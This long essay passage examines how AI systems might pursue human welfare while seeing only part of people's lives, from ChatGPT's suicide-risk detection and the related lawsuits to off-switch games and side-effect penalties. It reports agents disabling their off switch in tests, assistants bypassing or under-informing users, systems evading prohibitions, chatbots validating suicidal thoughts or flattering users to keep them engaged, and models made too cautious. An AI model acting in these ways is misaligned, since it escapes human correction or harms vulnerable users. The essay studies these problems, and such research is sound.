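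The Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, also covers claims that a model can't verify. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports an update that made several older aims more explicit: models should respect users' relationships with other people, pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk, and avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be connected with distress. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user writes that aircraft are hovering over his house and stealing his thoughts. The model can't see the sky, so it acknowledges that what he is noticing may be unusual. But it tells him plainly that no aircraft can take his thoughts, and asks whether he would talk to a doctor or a friend.

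### From a message to a phone call

The first response available is the model's own reply, which can offer sympathy, ask a question, or suggest a crisis line such as 988 in the United States. In September 2025, OpenAI also began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which OpenAI says apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

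In May 2026, OpenAI added a way to alert someone outside the conversation. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how an adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring finds that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her contact and suggests ways to approach him herself. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, usually aiming to do so within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging him to check in. Parents who have linked a teenager's account to their own can receive similar alerts.

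OpenAI's description includes no later step in which the contact reports whether he reached her or how she was. The system's only further evidence is whether she writes again. If she doesn't, she may be dead, may have moved to another chatbot because the alert embarrassed her, or may be staying with her sister and feeling better.

### OpenAI's figures

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated from its own traffic that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It warned that both estimates might change materially as its methods improved. Both estimates rely on what people write to ChatGPT, so they miss users who are planning suicide but show no sign of it in their messages.

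OpenAI also reported that an update to its GPT-5 model had improved replies about suicide and self-harm:

| What OpenAI tested | Who judged the replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT traffic | OpenAI's own estimate | 65% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines than with the August version of GPT-5 |
| Difficult conversations (630 in the comparison) | Clinicians OpenAI had recruited | 52% fewer undesired replies than with the older GPT-4o |
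| More than 1,000 difficult conversations | An automated grader | 91% of replies met the guidelines, up from 77% |

The last result means that failures fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%, which is roughly in line with the other two measures. For real traffic, OpenAI reported the size of the drop but not the starting rate. It chose the test conversations because earlier models handled them badly, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* points out that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary use. Across the sensitive topics they reviewed, the clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies, compared with the 50% expected from two people tossing coins.

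All three measures score what the model wrote. None records what happened to the user afterwards, so a 65% fall in poor replies could have saved many lives or hardly any. Some benefit is reasonable to expect, since experienced clinicians helped write the guidelines.

### A detector and a million users

Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, write something that shows real suicidal intent. If a detector catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly. Only about 12% of its flags are right, because there are about 666 people not at risk for every one who is. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for rare diseases and says that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

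The designers can make the detector stricter or have people review its flags. In the table, the stricter detector catches 60% of people at risk and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The reviewers forward 90% of the first detector's correct flags and 5% of its wrong ones. All these rates are invented.

| | People flagged | Correctly | Share correct | At risk but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 11,335 | 1,350 | 12% | 150 |
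| Stricter detector | 1,899 | 900 | 47% | 600 |
| First detector, then reviewers | 1,714 | 1,215 | 71% | 285 |

Human review looks like the best of these options, but at ten minutes a case it would take 47 people working full time for every million users. Reviewers also read the same conversation as the detector, so if the woman has written only that she is tired of everything, even a psychiatrist can't tell whether she means the baby. The error rate for cases like hers is probably higher than the assumed 5%.

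Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous content but also flags more people who are safe. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that some content got past its blocks, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity, and says that the company is adjusting its thresholds. Paying attention to indirect signs, as the Model Spec now asks more explicitly, also catches more cases and flags more safe people, since many people who are in no danger say they are tired of everything.

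MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* describes an audit of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Its developer, Slingshot, used a language model to screen 20,000 conversations, and the model marked 800 as high risk. Ash's own safety classifier had caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and judged 80 to be high risk, but Ash had replied suitably in 77 of them. That leaves 3 failures among the 800 marked conversations, or 0.38%.

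The classifier did considerably worse than that figure suggests. If all 456 of its flags were correct, it missed 80 of 536 risky conversations, or 15%, though the chatbot's ordinary replies made up for nearly all of those misses. The 800 conversations also include 264 that clinicians didn't consider high risk. Excluding them would raise the failure rate to 3 in 536, or about 0.56%. Because nobody checked the 19,200 conversations that the language model passed over, the audit's paper, *Beyond Simulations* (2026), calls its figure a lower bound.

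### What a false alarm costs

Whether a detector that is right 12% of the time is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. The first detector makes 7.4 wrong flags for each right one. Acting on all of them therefore does more good than harm only if

benefit to a person at risk > 7.4 × harm to a person wrongly flagged

Asking a kind question and giving the number of a crisis line easily pass this test. The tired mother loses a few seconds and may be mildly annoyed, while someone in danger may call. Missing someone in danger does much more harm than bothering someone who is not, so the threshold for this response should be low, perhaps lower than the detector's.

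Suppose that every flag sends the police to the user's home. The mother opens the door to two officers at three in the morning while her neighbors watch, and she may never again tell anyone that she is struggling. A correct flag could do 7.4 times as much good as that harm, because a life might be at stake. But a flag is correct if the user expressed an intention, and few people who do so die that week. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 49,000 suicides in the United States in 2023. At that rate, about three in a million people die by suicide in an average week, compared with the 1,500 in the example who write about it. Chatbot users may differ from the average American, but even if all three were among the 11,335 people flagged, the police would make nearly 4,000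 visits for each death they had a chance to prevent.

An alert to a friend falls between the two. With reviewers, there are only about two wrong flags for every five right ones, and a call from a friend does less harm than a visit from the police. It may also help people who are miserable but wouldn't have died. A service can sensibly use all of these responses, with a different threshold for each. OpenAI seems to do roughly this, since a crisis line can appear without any review but an alert requires one.

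A mild response can still do harm if it takes the place of help. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of research on chatbots and young people, cites a study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice, possibly because developers had made the models too cautious. It also cites findings that chatbots sometimes show crisis lines to people at low risk and miss obvious danger. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes another experiment, in which Judd and colleagues found that OLMo, an openly available model, became less likely to invite further conversation as the user showed more signs of risk. Clinicians recommend the opposite. Without that invitation, users may not explain what they meant, which leaves the system with less information about them.

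### Independent tests

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed independent test of current models, suggests that they recognise a crisis better than they handle it. The test gave 25 leading models 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm in which clinicians had written the user's side. Three AI judges, whose decisions were checked against clinicians', scored each model's last reply using a list, specific to that conversation, of about ten things a good reply should do. The typical model earned 71% of the available points and the best earned 88%. Reference replies earned 99%, partly because a model had drafted them using the list before a clinician revised them.

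In 35% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step that clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular service. In most of these conversations the model still offered some way to reach a person, but in 5.5% it never did. The typical model scored 94.5% on avoiding harmful content but only 46% on calming the situation down. The best model scored 75% on calming the situation down, so Rein and colleagues doubt that the limits of current technology explain the problem. A benchmark that only checked whether models refused dangerous requests would have missed most of these failures.

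Models did worse on longer conversations, scoring 74% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations of several turns. In a separate set of 20 hostile sessions of about 40 exchanges each, all with one small Google model, 18 had at least one violation, most often flattery that kept the user engaged. *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study comparing models with clinicians, found that the course of a conversation made models worse at detecting suicidal ideation. Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026) found that all the models they tested were poor at handling indirect or ambiguous signs of risk, which is where detection most needs to improve.

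A reply can include a crisis line and still be unsafe. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a simulated conversation with a suicidal teenage girl in which the chatbot Grok 4.3 provided crisis lines while validating her suicidal thoughts. A program that searched for phone numbers would have passed these replies. This was a single run, so it is weak evidence of how often Grok does this.

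The protection a user gets also depends on how she reaches the model. Cantor and colleagues asked five chatbots 30 questions, each 100 times through the public website and 100 times through the *application programming interface* (API), which other companies use to build their own products on the model. For the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer, the models gave a direct answer 5% of the time on the websites and 25% through the API. A direct answer can be a good one, as when someone asks for advice about suicidal thoughts, so the overall rates don't rank the chatbots by safety. But the difference on the most dangerous questions is worrying, because a child who confides in a video game character may be talking to a well-known model without the safeguards its maker put on the website.

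*It is the journey not the destination* argues that some users get worse over days or weeks without receiving a single unsafe reply, because they sleep less, see fewer people and organise their lives around the chatbot. Tests that score replies one at a time can't detect this decline, so even a perfect score doesn't rule it out.

### What the lawsuits allege

Families have sued OpenAI over deaths that they blame partly on ChatGPT. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits against the company in San Francisco, some over harms other than death. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among the eight that the original motion described, including one over Adam Raine, who was 16. By June there were at least 18 cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To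 Market Without Proper Testing*. Florida also sued in June. Eight other states sued on October 14, mainly alleging that OpenAI had made unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

Many of the complaints allege that ChatGPT violated both halves of Asimov's First Law, doing harm by encouraging suicide and allowing harm through inaction. Kristie Carrier's suit says that her daughter Alice expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times over 18 months, and that OpenAI never alerted a crisis service or her family. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, say that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life at 2:10 one morning in March 2026 and died 23 days later. His mother told reporters that she had been asleep in the same house and that nothing woke her (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old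 Mathias Habib*, 2026).

These are the families' accounts, and Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has yet established what the states allege. In the Raine case, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that Raine's misuse of ChatGPT caused the harm, to the extent that anything could be said to have caused it, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reported that OpenAI responded to the states by pointing to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

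In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit over a murder and suicide continue alongside a related one in state court, without deciding whether ChatGPT had caused either death (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* gives his reasons). An earlier case against another company, Character Technologies, was settled. Lawyers disagree about whether the court in that case treated the chatbot as a product, which would make it easier to sue over a bad design. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says it did, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the court left the question open.

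If one of these cases reaches trial, the jury will probably have to consider whether the person would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently or alerted someone. The transcripts show what the chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened otherwise. How courts rule on liability for inaction could also affect what companies choose to monitor. If a company is liable for warnings it detected and ignored, but not for warnings it never looked for, it can reduce its liability by looking less. The words "to its knowledge" created the same loophole in the First Law.

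Legislators have begun to set duties for chatbots directly. A California law on companion chatbots took effect in 2026, and the parents of a 13-year-old girl have already used it against Google. They say its Gemini chatbot helped her plan her suicide. She did not attempt suicide. Google told reporters that its AI search features connect people in crisis with real-world support, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*.

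### Whether seeing more would help

More context helps a chatbot interpret an ambiguous message. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. A model writes them only in rare, serious cases, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In OpenAI's internal tests on simulated high-risk cases where the signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39%.

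One flag from the detector raises the chance that a user is at risk from 1 in 667 to about 1 in 8. A second sign can raise it much further. If last week's conversation contains one that is ten times as common among people at risk as among others, and the two signs are independent, the chance rises to about 57%. But signs from the same person are seldom independent. A novelist who is writing about a suicide will produce alarming messages every day for months, and the later messages add almost no new evidence of risk.

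Notes can also be wrong. OpenAI's summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken summary could affect a user's later conversations about other things. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about most people but provides little evidence about the few whose summaries were mistaken.

To find the 1,500 people at risk among a million users, a program has to examine everyone's conversations, and human reviewers then read some of the most private things people ever write. Trusted Contact limits this intrusion by asking for consent, withholding transcripts and involving only someone the user has chosen. As a result, it misses people who have no friend to name, and probably those who are determined not to be stopped.

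Finding out what happens to users would take even more data. Suppose one in 1,000 flagged people would die within a year without an alert, and that alerts prevent a fifth of those deaths. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need roughly 350,000 people in each group. A large service might have that many, but it would have to match their accounts to death registers, which requires knowing who they are. Without such a trial, a company can know that its replies have improved without knowing whether fewer people are dying.

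People may also write less if they know that a message could bring someone to their door. Suppose better monitoring raises the share of risky conversations that the detector catches from 90% to 95%, but one at-risk user in ten stops mentioning suicide. Of the original 1,500 people, 1,350 still write about it and the detector catches about 1,283, 67 fewer than before. The 150 who stopped also lose the supportive replies they used to get. The share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal intent falls from 0.15% to 0.135%, and the company could easily mistake that drop for success.

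## Ways to act when much is unseen

Nobody who looks after other people sees the whole of their lives. A family doctor sees most patients for a few minutes a few times a year, parents see little of what happens at school, and a government that brings clean water to a city knows almost nothing about the people who drink it. All of them still help people live longer and better lives, so partial knowledge can't by itself disqualify an AI system from pursuing human welfare.

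That argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a machine would do as well, because human care may work despite its blind spots for reasons that don't apply to machines.

### How far the comparison with human carers holds

Human carers can draw on their own experience to work out what someone needs. A nurse who has had toothache can guess why a man who can't speak is refusing food. A language model has never had toothache, but it has been trained on thousands of descriptions of it and may well make the same guess. For an illness the nurse has never had, the model may do better. Human carers also misjudge people whose lives are unlike theirs. An AI system's lack of personal experience is therefore a smaller disadvantage than it looks, and it matters most for kinds of suffering that people rarely describe in writing.

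Correction by other people matters more. Babies scream, patients change doctors, pharmacists query doses and voters remove ministers. Carers are often wrong about what people need, and much of their success comes from finding out when they are wrong. People can correct an AI system too, but only if they notice the harm and can report it, and somebody then changes the system. If an AI system puts a man on a locked ward and his messages go through that same system, he has lost most of this protection.

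When one AI system replaces many people, harmful mistakes can become less likely but affect far more people at once. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have a 5% chance of picking up a bad habit that harms ten patients. About 50 doctors will pick it up, harming about 500 patients. If one AI system replaces all the doctors and has the same 5% chance of learning the habit, the average is still 500, but there is a 95% chance that nobody is harmed and a 5% chance that 10,000 people are. The habit is also harder to detect. Researchers could find the 50 doctors by comparing their patients with everyone else's, but when every patient has the same system, there is no other group to compare them with. But once the system's makers know about the habit, they can correct it everywhere overnight.

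Doctors also don't search very hard for ways to meet a goal. A doctor who wants fewer deaths on her ward considers a few treatments she knows and stops when one seems good enough. She is unlikely to think of lowering the count by moving dying patients across the county line, and she would be ashamed to do it. Governments with numerical targets are more like an AI system under strong optimisation pressure, and people first noticed Goodhart's law in governments.

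The comparison therefore shows that a system needn't see everything to pursue human welfare, but it gives little assurance about a system that nobody corrects, works in every town at once, and searches far harder for plans than a person would. Good carers who know they see only part of a life tend to doubt their own judgment of what is best, ask questions, avoid actions they can't undo, and follow rules. Researchers have worked on ways for machines to do much the same.

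### Doubting the objective

Suppose the town's system is deciding whether to move the 80-year-old man to a sheltered flat. With probability 0.8, the move does him 10 units of good. Otherwise it does him 60 units of harm, because he depended on something in his old street that isn't in any record. The expected value of moving him is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, compared with 0 for leaving him at home. A system that treated its written objective as a complete account of his welfare would count only the gain and move him.

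In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that a system should treat its written objective as evidence of what its designers want. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her objective gives lava an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive into it. But a robot that is given the terrain she had in mind can infer that her objective is not evidence about lava, because an objective with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behavior on that terrain.

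They assume that the chance of a designer writing a particular objective is proportional to

e^(β × true value of the behavior that the objective produces in training)

where a larger β means a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true objective. The robot draws a sample of these and chooses the route that does best if the worst of them is true.

The researchers tested this on small simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of each test map. In the simple versions, the robot reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that followed its instructions literally drove across it. The first robot also avoided lava in a harder version, where it had no lava detector and saw each square as 50 numbers. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the terrain types the engineer knew about, because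 the classifier could label lava as the target. A town system that receives diagnosis codes instead of doctors' notes could have a similar problem.

Planning for the worst case partly addresses the problem of omitted attributes. If no plan in ten years of records locked a resident in, the records fit equally well with a council that doesn't mind locked doors and one that strongly objects to them. A system that plans for the worst case will leave the doors unlocked, even though nobody included freedom in its objective.

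This works only if the new situation looks new to the system. Lava gave the robot unfamiliar readings, but if the man's data in the sheltered flat look just like those of contented residents, the system has no reason for doubt. The possible objectives it considers must also include something close to the true one. Because the system avoids whatever it can't evaluate, it also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell's group gives the example of a giant pot of gold. For the town, the good surprise might be a new treatment.

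### Letting people switch the system off

Uncertainty about the objective can also give a system a reason to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. If she always decides correctly, she permits the action when its value to her, U, is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting or of switching off. It beats the better of those two by

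min(average gain from good cases, average loss avoided in bad cases)

where each average runs over all cases and counts the others as zero. For the man's move these are 8 and 12, so letting someone decide who knows his situation is worth 8 more than leaving him at home.

An article in Quanta Magazine describes a robot deciding whether to book a woman an expensive hotel room. The robot estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10. If every value in that range is equally likely, asking her first raises the average to +18. The computer scientist Stuart Russell built on this idea to propose that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

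A robot loses its reason to wait as it becomes certain of what a person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with no uncertainty about this will be willing to wait only if the person never makes mistakes. A robot that is right about what she wants has less need of her, but a system can also become certain of something false. If every objective it considers leaves out the man's attachment to his street, more data will make it more certain without revealing the omission. Even a system that knows exactly what he values may lack a fact about the world that his daughter knows.

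Some people shouldn't have the off switch. The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off button. It models ordinary mistakes with the same formula that the theory of RLHF uses for unreliable evaluators, here comparing an action worth U with doing nothing. If β in that formula is 0.1, the man's daughter would refuse the good move 27% of the time but permit the bad one only about once in 400 times, so she is most reliable when the stakes are highest. A person who can't see a loss errs in the opposite direction and may approve the bad move every time.

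### When the assistant knows something she doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, changed the game so that neither side need see everything. In their main example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her assistant knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following to both of them:

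| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, she refuses on version 1.0, where she expects a payoff of −1 from running the code, and agrees on version 2.0, where she expects 2. The average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 1.75. The whole gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0. That code works, but she refuses it when the assistant waits because she can't tell it from code that would crash her computer.

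Even when a person is perfectly rational and an assistant shares her goals exactly, they can do best if the assistant sometimes acts without asking her. Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant never needs to do this if she knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to wait for her if it knows everything she knows. Both results hold even if neither of them sees the full state of the world.

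Communication can remove the problem. If the assistant can tell her which code it has, she makes the right choice in all four cases and the average rises to 2. Any assistant that can tell her everything it has observed can always wait without loss. If she can instead tell the assistant everything she has observed, it can decide alone without loss.

More communication never lowers the best result the person and the assistant can reach, but a little more can make the assistant wait less. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which an assistant that always waits would almost never wait if it had one more message to choose from. Giving the person more information can also make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three operating systems, the assistant always waits if the person sees only the first digit of her version number, and their average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number,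 they can average 4/3, but only if the assistant runs one kind of code without asking.

She also has to work out what it means when the assistant waits. If she ignores that clue, giving her more information can make the outcome worse, so an assistant may do better by keeping her less informed, as in the earlier cases of interference with observations.

In this model, bypassing her is good for her because the numbers in the table are all she cares about. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers may leave out part of what people want. To an outsider, an assistant that bypasses her because it knows more looks the same as one that does so because its objective is wrong. A town could reasonably insist that its system always wait and accept the loss, which is 0.75 in the file example. Improving the system's explanations would be better still, since an assistant that can explain everything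 relevant doesn't need to bypass anyone.

### Asking

In these games, getting an answer has no drawback. Suppose instead that asking the man's daughter about the move subtracts 1 from the payoff, for her time and the delay. If she knows what he would lose, the system makes the good move and drops the bad one, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. If she notices the loss only half the time, the bad move goes ahead in 10% of all cases, and asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 1. If she notices it less than about 42% of the time, the system would do better to leave him at home without asking.

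Asking more people helps if they notice different things. Suppose the man's neighbor also notices the loss half the time, independently of his daughter, and either of them can veto the move. Asking both is then worth 3, and adding a third such person raises this to 3.5. Adding a fourth would lower it, because the burden of asking would outweigh the benefit. But if the neighbor knows only what the daughter has told her, asking both is worth 0, because the second answer adds nothing and asking for it lowers the value by 1. The town should ask people who see different parts of the man's life, such as his daughter and the barber he visits every month.

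Questions can also change the person who answers them. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) models a system that can choose to observe a hidden state, though doing so may make later states worse. One example is an app that must survey users about their emotions to adapt its support to them. An old man who has to rate his loneliness every morning may feel lonelier or stop answering. By the fortieth request for approval, his daughter may say yes without reading it. If the extra requests lower her chance of noticing a loss below 42%, asking her is worse than doing nothing.

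A system also has to ask the right questions. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models do this. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of choosing actions over time when part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is the task a user has in mind. The language model sees only the conversation, and after each reply it either asks another question or commits to a task.

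The researchers took tasks from shopping, professional work and coding, and had a language model play a user who starts out vague. A shopper looking for a particular toy excavator, for example, might first say she needs something to keep a boy busy. The model being tested had to pick the user's task from 15 candidates, so random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. With the vaguest requests, 14 models averaged 22% accuracy on shopping, 28% on professional work and 32% on coding. Some models chose an answer very early, and GPT-5.4 usually chose within about two turns.

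In a separate test with more specific requests for five products, people playing the assistant found the right one 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the typical one. With only 50 human sessions, the gap between people and the best model could well be due to chance. In a follow-up test, the models read the conversations that people had conducted, and the typical model picked the right product 49.5% of the time. So the models were poor at getting good answers in their own conversations, even though they could use the ones people had obtained.

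These results probably understate what current systems can do, because newer models have come out since and the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum. The study's task is easier than the town's problem in one respect, because the user always has access to the right answer. The daughter can't tell the system about a loss she doesn't know about, however well it phrases the question.

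### Disturbing as little as possible

If nobody can say what a plan will destroy, a system can at least try to change little. Freezing every attribute that the objective omits is hard to do and also prevents improvements, so researchers have tried penalties instead. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave an agent

reward for the task − β × deviation from a baseline

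where a larger β makes the agent more cautious. An agent that has to cross a room will then walk around a vase, because the detour costs little. An agent told to make an omelette will still break the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough. A strict ban on irreversible changes would have ruled out the omelette altogether.

Their measure of deviation is *relative reachability*. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent could get from state x to state y, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

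deviation = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(current state; s))

The agent receives a penalty for every state its actions have made harder to reach. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline, gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

The choice of baseline turned out to matter as much as the measure:

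| Baseline | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent prevents changes that other people make | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work | It earns a reward for saving a vase, then puts it back where it will break |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its last action | The agent ignores delayed effects | It puts a vase on a moving belt, and the vase breaks later |

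An agent using the third baseline can deal with delayed effects by simulating what would happen if it did nothing more. In the town, the mistake in the second row would give the system a reason to let a man die after rescuing him, because he would have died without it.

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some extra reward functions, which can be random. For each, Q is how well the agent could do at that goal after taking an action. The agent then maximizes

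task reward − λ × (sum of |Q after the action − Q after doing nothing|) / (sum of Q after doing nothing)

An action that greatly changes how well the agent could pursue many unrelated goals has probably also affected the goal that people really have. In one small test world, five random reward functions were enough to stop the agent from getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. The full method was the only one of the seven variants and rivals tested that passed in all five test worlds.

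The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that disables the switch can pursue nearly every goal better than one that people have shut down. Penalizing only losses would allow the agent to disable the switch, and the variant with that penalty did so in the tests. Turner and colleagues see the penalty on gains as an advantage over Russell's approach, which Carey showed in 2018 depends on giving people's preferences the right form.

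Penalizing increases in the system's abilities creates a difficulty for a protective goal. Saving a man's life greatly improves the system's ability to pursue any goal that involves him, so the method penalizes the rescue. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing every difference can hinder desirable change more than penalizing only decreases does. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses a penalty for negative changes only, which would leave rescues unpenalized but gives up the protection for the off switch.

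Both measures also depend on what the agent can observe. The experiments on relative reachability used a perfect model of the environment to predict the effects of inaction, and they compared every pair of states. Turner and colleagues only speculated that a few relevant goals would make an agent conservative when part of the world is hidden. If only the man's address changes in the system's data when he moves, the system will calculate a small penalty however much he has lost.

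These measures also track the agent's options rather than the man's. A system that locks him in can unlock the door at any time, so most states remain within its reach, but he can't get back the year he spent locked in. The measures handle death, which no later action can reverse, much better than years of reversible misery.

Somebody also has to choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust λ while the system runs, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. For a town, such a guarantee could cover only the undesirable outcomes that somebody detects.

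### Rules about actions

Another approach is to judge an action by what kind of action it is, without predicting its effects. Weld and Etzioni's planner had to know every effect of its actions to avoid harm, so it could cut the power to a man whose oxygen machine appeared in no record. Suppose the town forbids the system to cut the power to a home until someone who lives there has agreed. The system can follow this rule if it knows only what it is about to do and whether a resident has agreed. The rule protects the man even though neither the system nor the people who wrote the rule knew about his machine.

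A good rule can also reflect knowledge that nobody has at the moment of acting. Hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs because of past errors, most of which neither nurse will have seen. Similarly, the town could study a hundred past moves to sheltered flats, find out how often they went badly, and write a rule for the next one. With the numbers above, leaving the decision to a system that can't see the loss gives −4, a ban on such moves gives 0, and a rule that requires asking the daughter gives 7.

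Rules also do harm where they don't fit. A ban is better than moving people without asking only if more than one move in seven goes badly. If one in twenty did, the residents would lose an average benefit of 6.5 for each move the ban prevented. Krakovna and colleagues similarly argue that constraints work well when people know exactly what an agent must avoid but are too rigid as a general safeguard. Asimov's First Law is written as a rule about actions, but a robot can't tell whether it is following the rule without knowing everything its actions cause.

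The larger problem is that a system can follow rules and still have a strong incentive to get around them. Quanta's article compares how AI systems get around prohibitions to how rich people get around tax laws. If a system's goal is to keep residents indoors and a rule forbids it to lock their doors, it could cancel the evening buses. Adding a rule about buses brings back the endless list of conditions that makes objectives so hard to write.

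Rules therefore work best when the system following them optimises only weakly. The town could give its system a procedure instead of a goal about people's lives. After a silent night, the system would phone the man, and if he hadn't answered by nine, it would ask the neighbor with a key to knock. Such a system doesn't pursue anyone's welfare, although the people who wrote the procedure do, and it could still save many lives. But it would never discover a better procedure by itself, and such discoveries are much of what people hope to gain from AI.

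### When waiting also costs lives

When in doubt, a system that follows any of these methods tends to hold back. Quanta's article describes self-driving cars that stalled in San Francisco streets because a plastic bag was blowing in front of them, and suggests that AI systems might get stuck forever asking questions or waiting in the off position. Holding back is usually safe for a robot that carries boxes. But if the system that looks after the eighty-year-old man waits because it isn't sure he has fallen, he may die on the kitchen floor.

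The objection also has a mathematical form. In an appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning for the worst case requires a reference point for measuring gains and losses. If the reference is doing nothing, a cautious system acts only when every objective it considers possible favors acting. If all but one of them favor sending someone to check on the man, and the last puts great weight on his privacy, the system sends no one. If the reference is sending someone, the same system with the same doubts sends someone, so caution alone doesn't determine which it should do.

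Inaction isn't well defined for some tasks. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If damage is measured against that crash, spilling coffee all over the car counts as no damage. They suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but say such a baseline is hard to define for tasks in general.

The cost of waiting changes the value of each choice about the sheltered flat. Suppose now that the man's present home is so dangerous that leaving him there is worth −10:

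| Choice | If staying is worth 0 | If staying is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Move him without asking | −4 | −4 |
| Leave him at home | 0 | −10 |
| Ask someone who always notices the loss | 7 | 5 |
| Ask someone who notices it half the time | 1 | 0 |

When staying is dangerous, moving him without asking is better than leaving him where he is, even though the move still does more harm than good on average. So the objection is right that a protective system can't treat inaction as safe. But asking is still the best choice, and if his daughter is fully informed, it stays the best until the penalty for asking reaches 10. This result supports asking about a move that can wait a week, but gives little support for asking when a man has stopped breathing.

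There are usually mild steps between drastic action and inaction, such as a neighbor knocking on the door or a chatbot mentioning a crisis line, that do little harm if they turn out to be unnecessary. The harm caused by inaction is a reason to take many more of these steps and to prepare them in advance. It is a much weaker reason to confine someone to a locked ward, where a mistake does serious harm and the person may be unable to report it.

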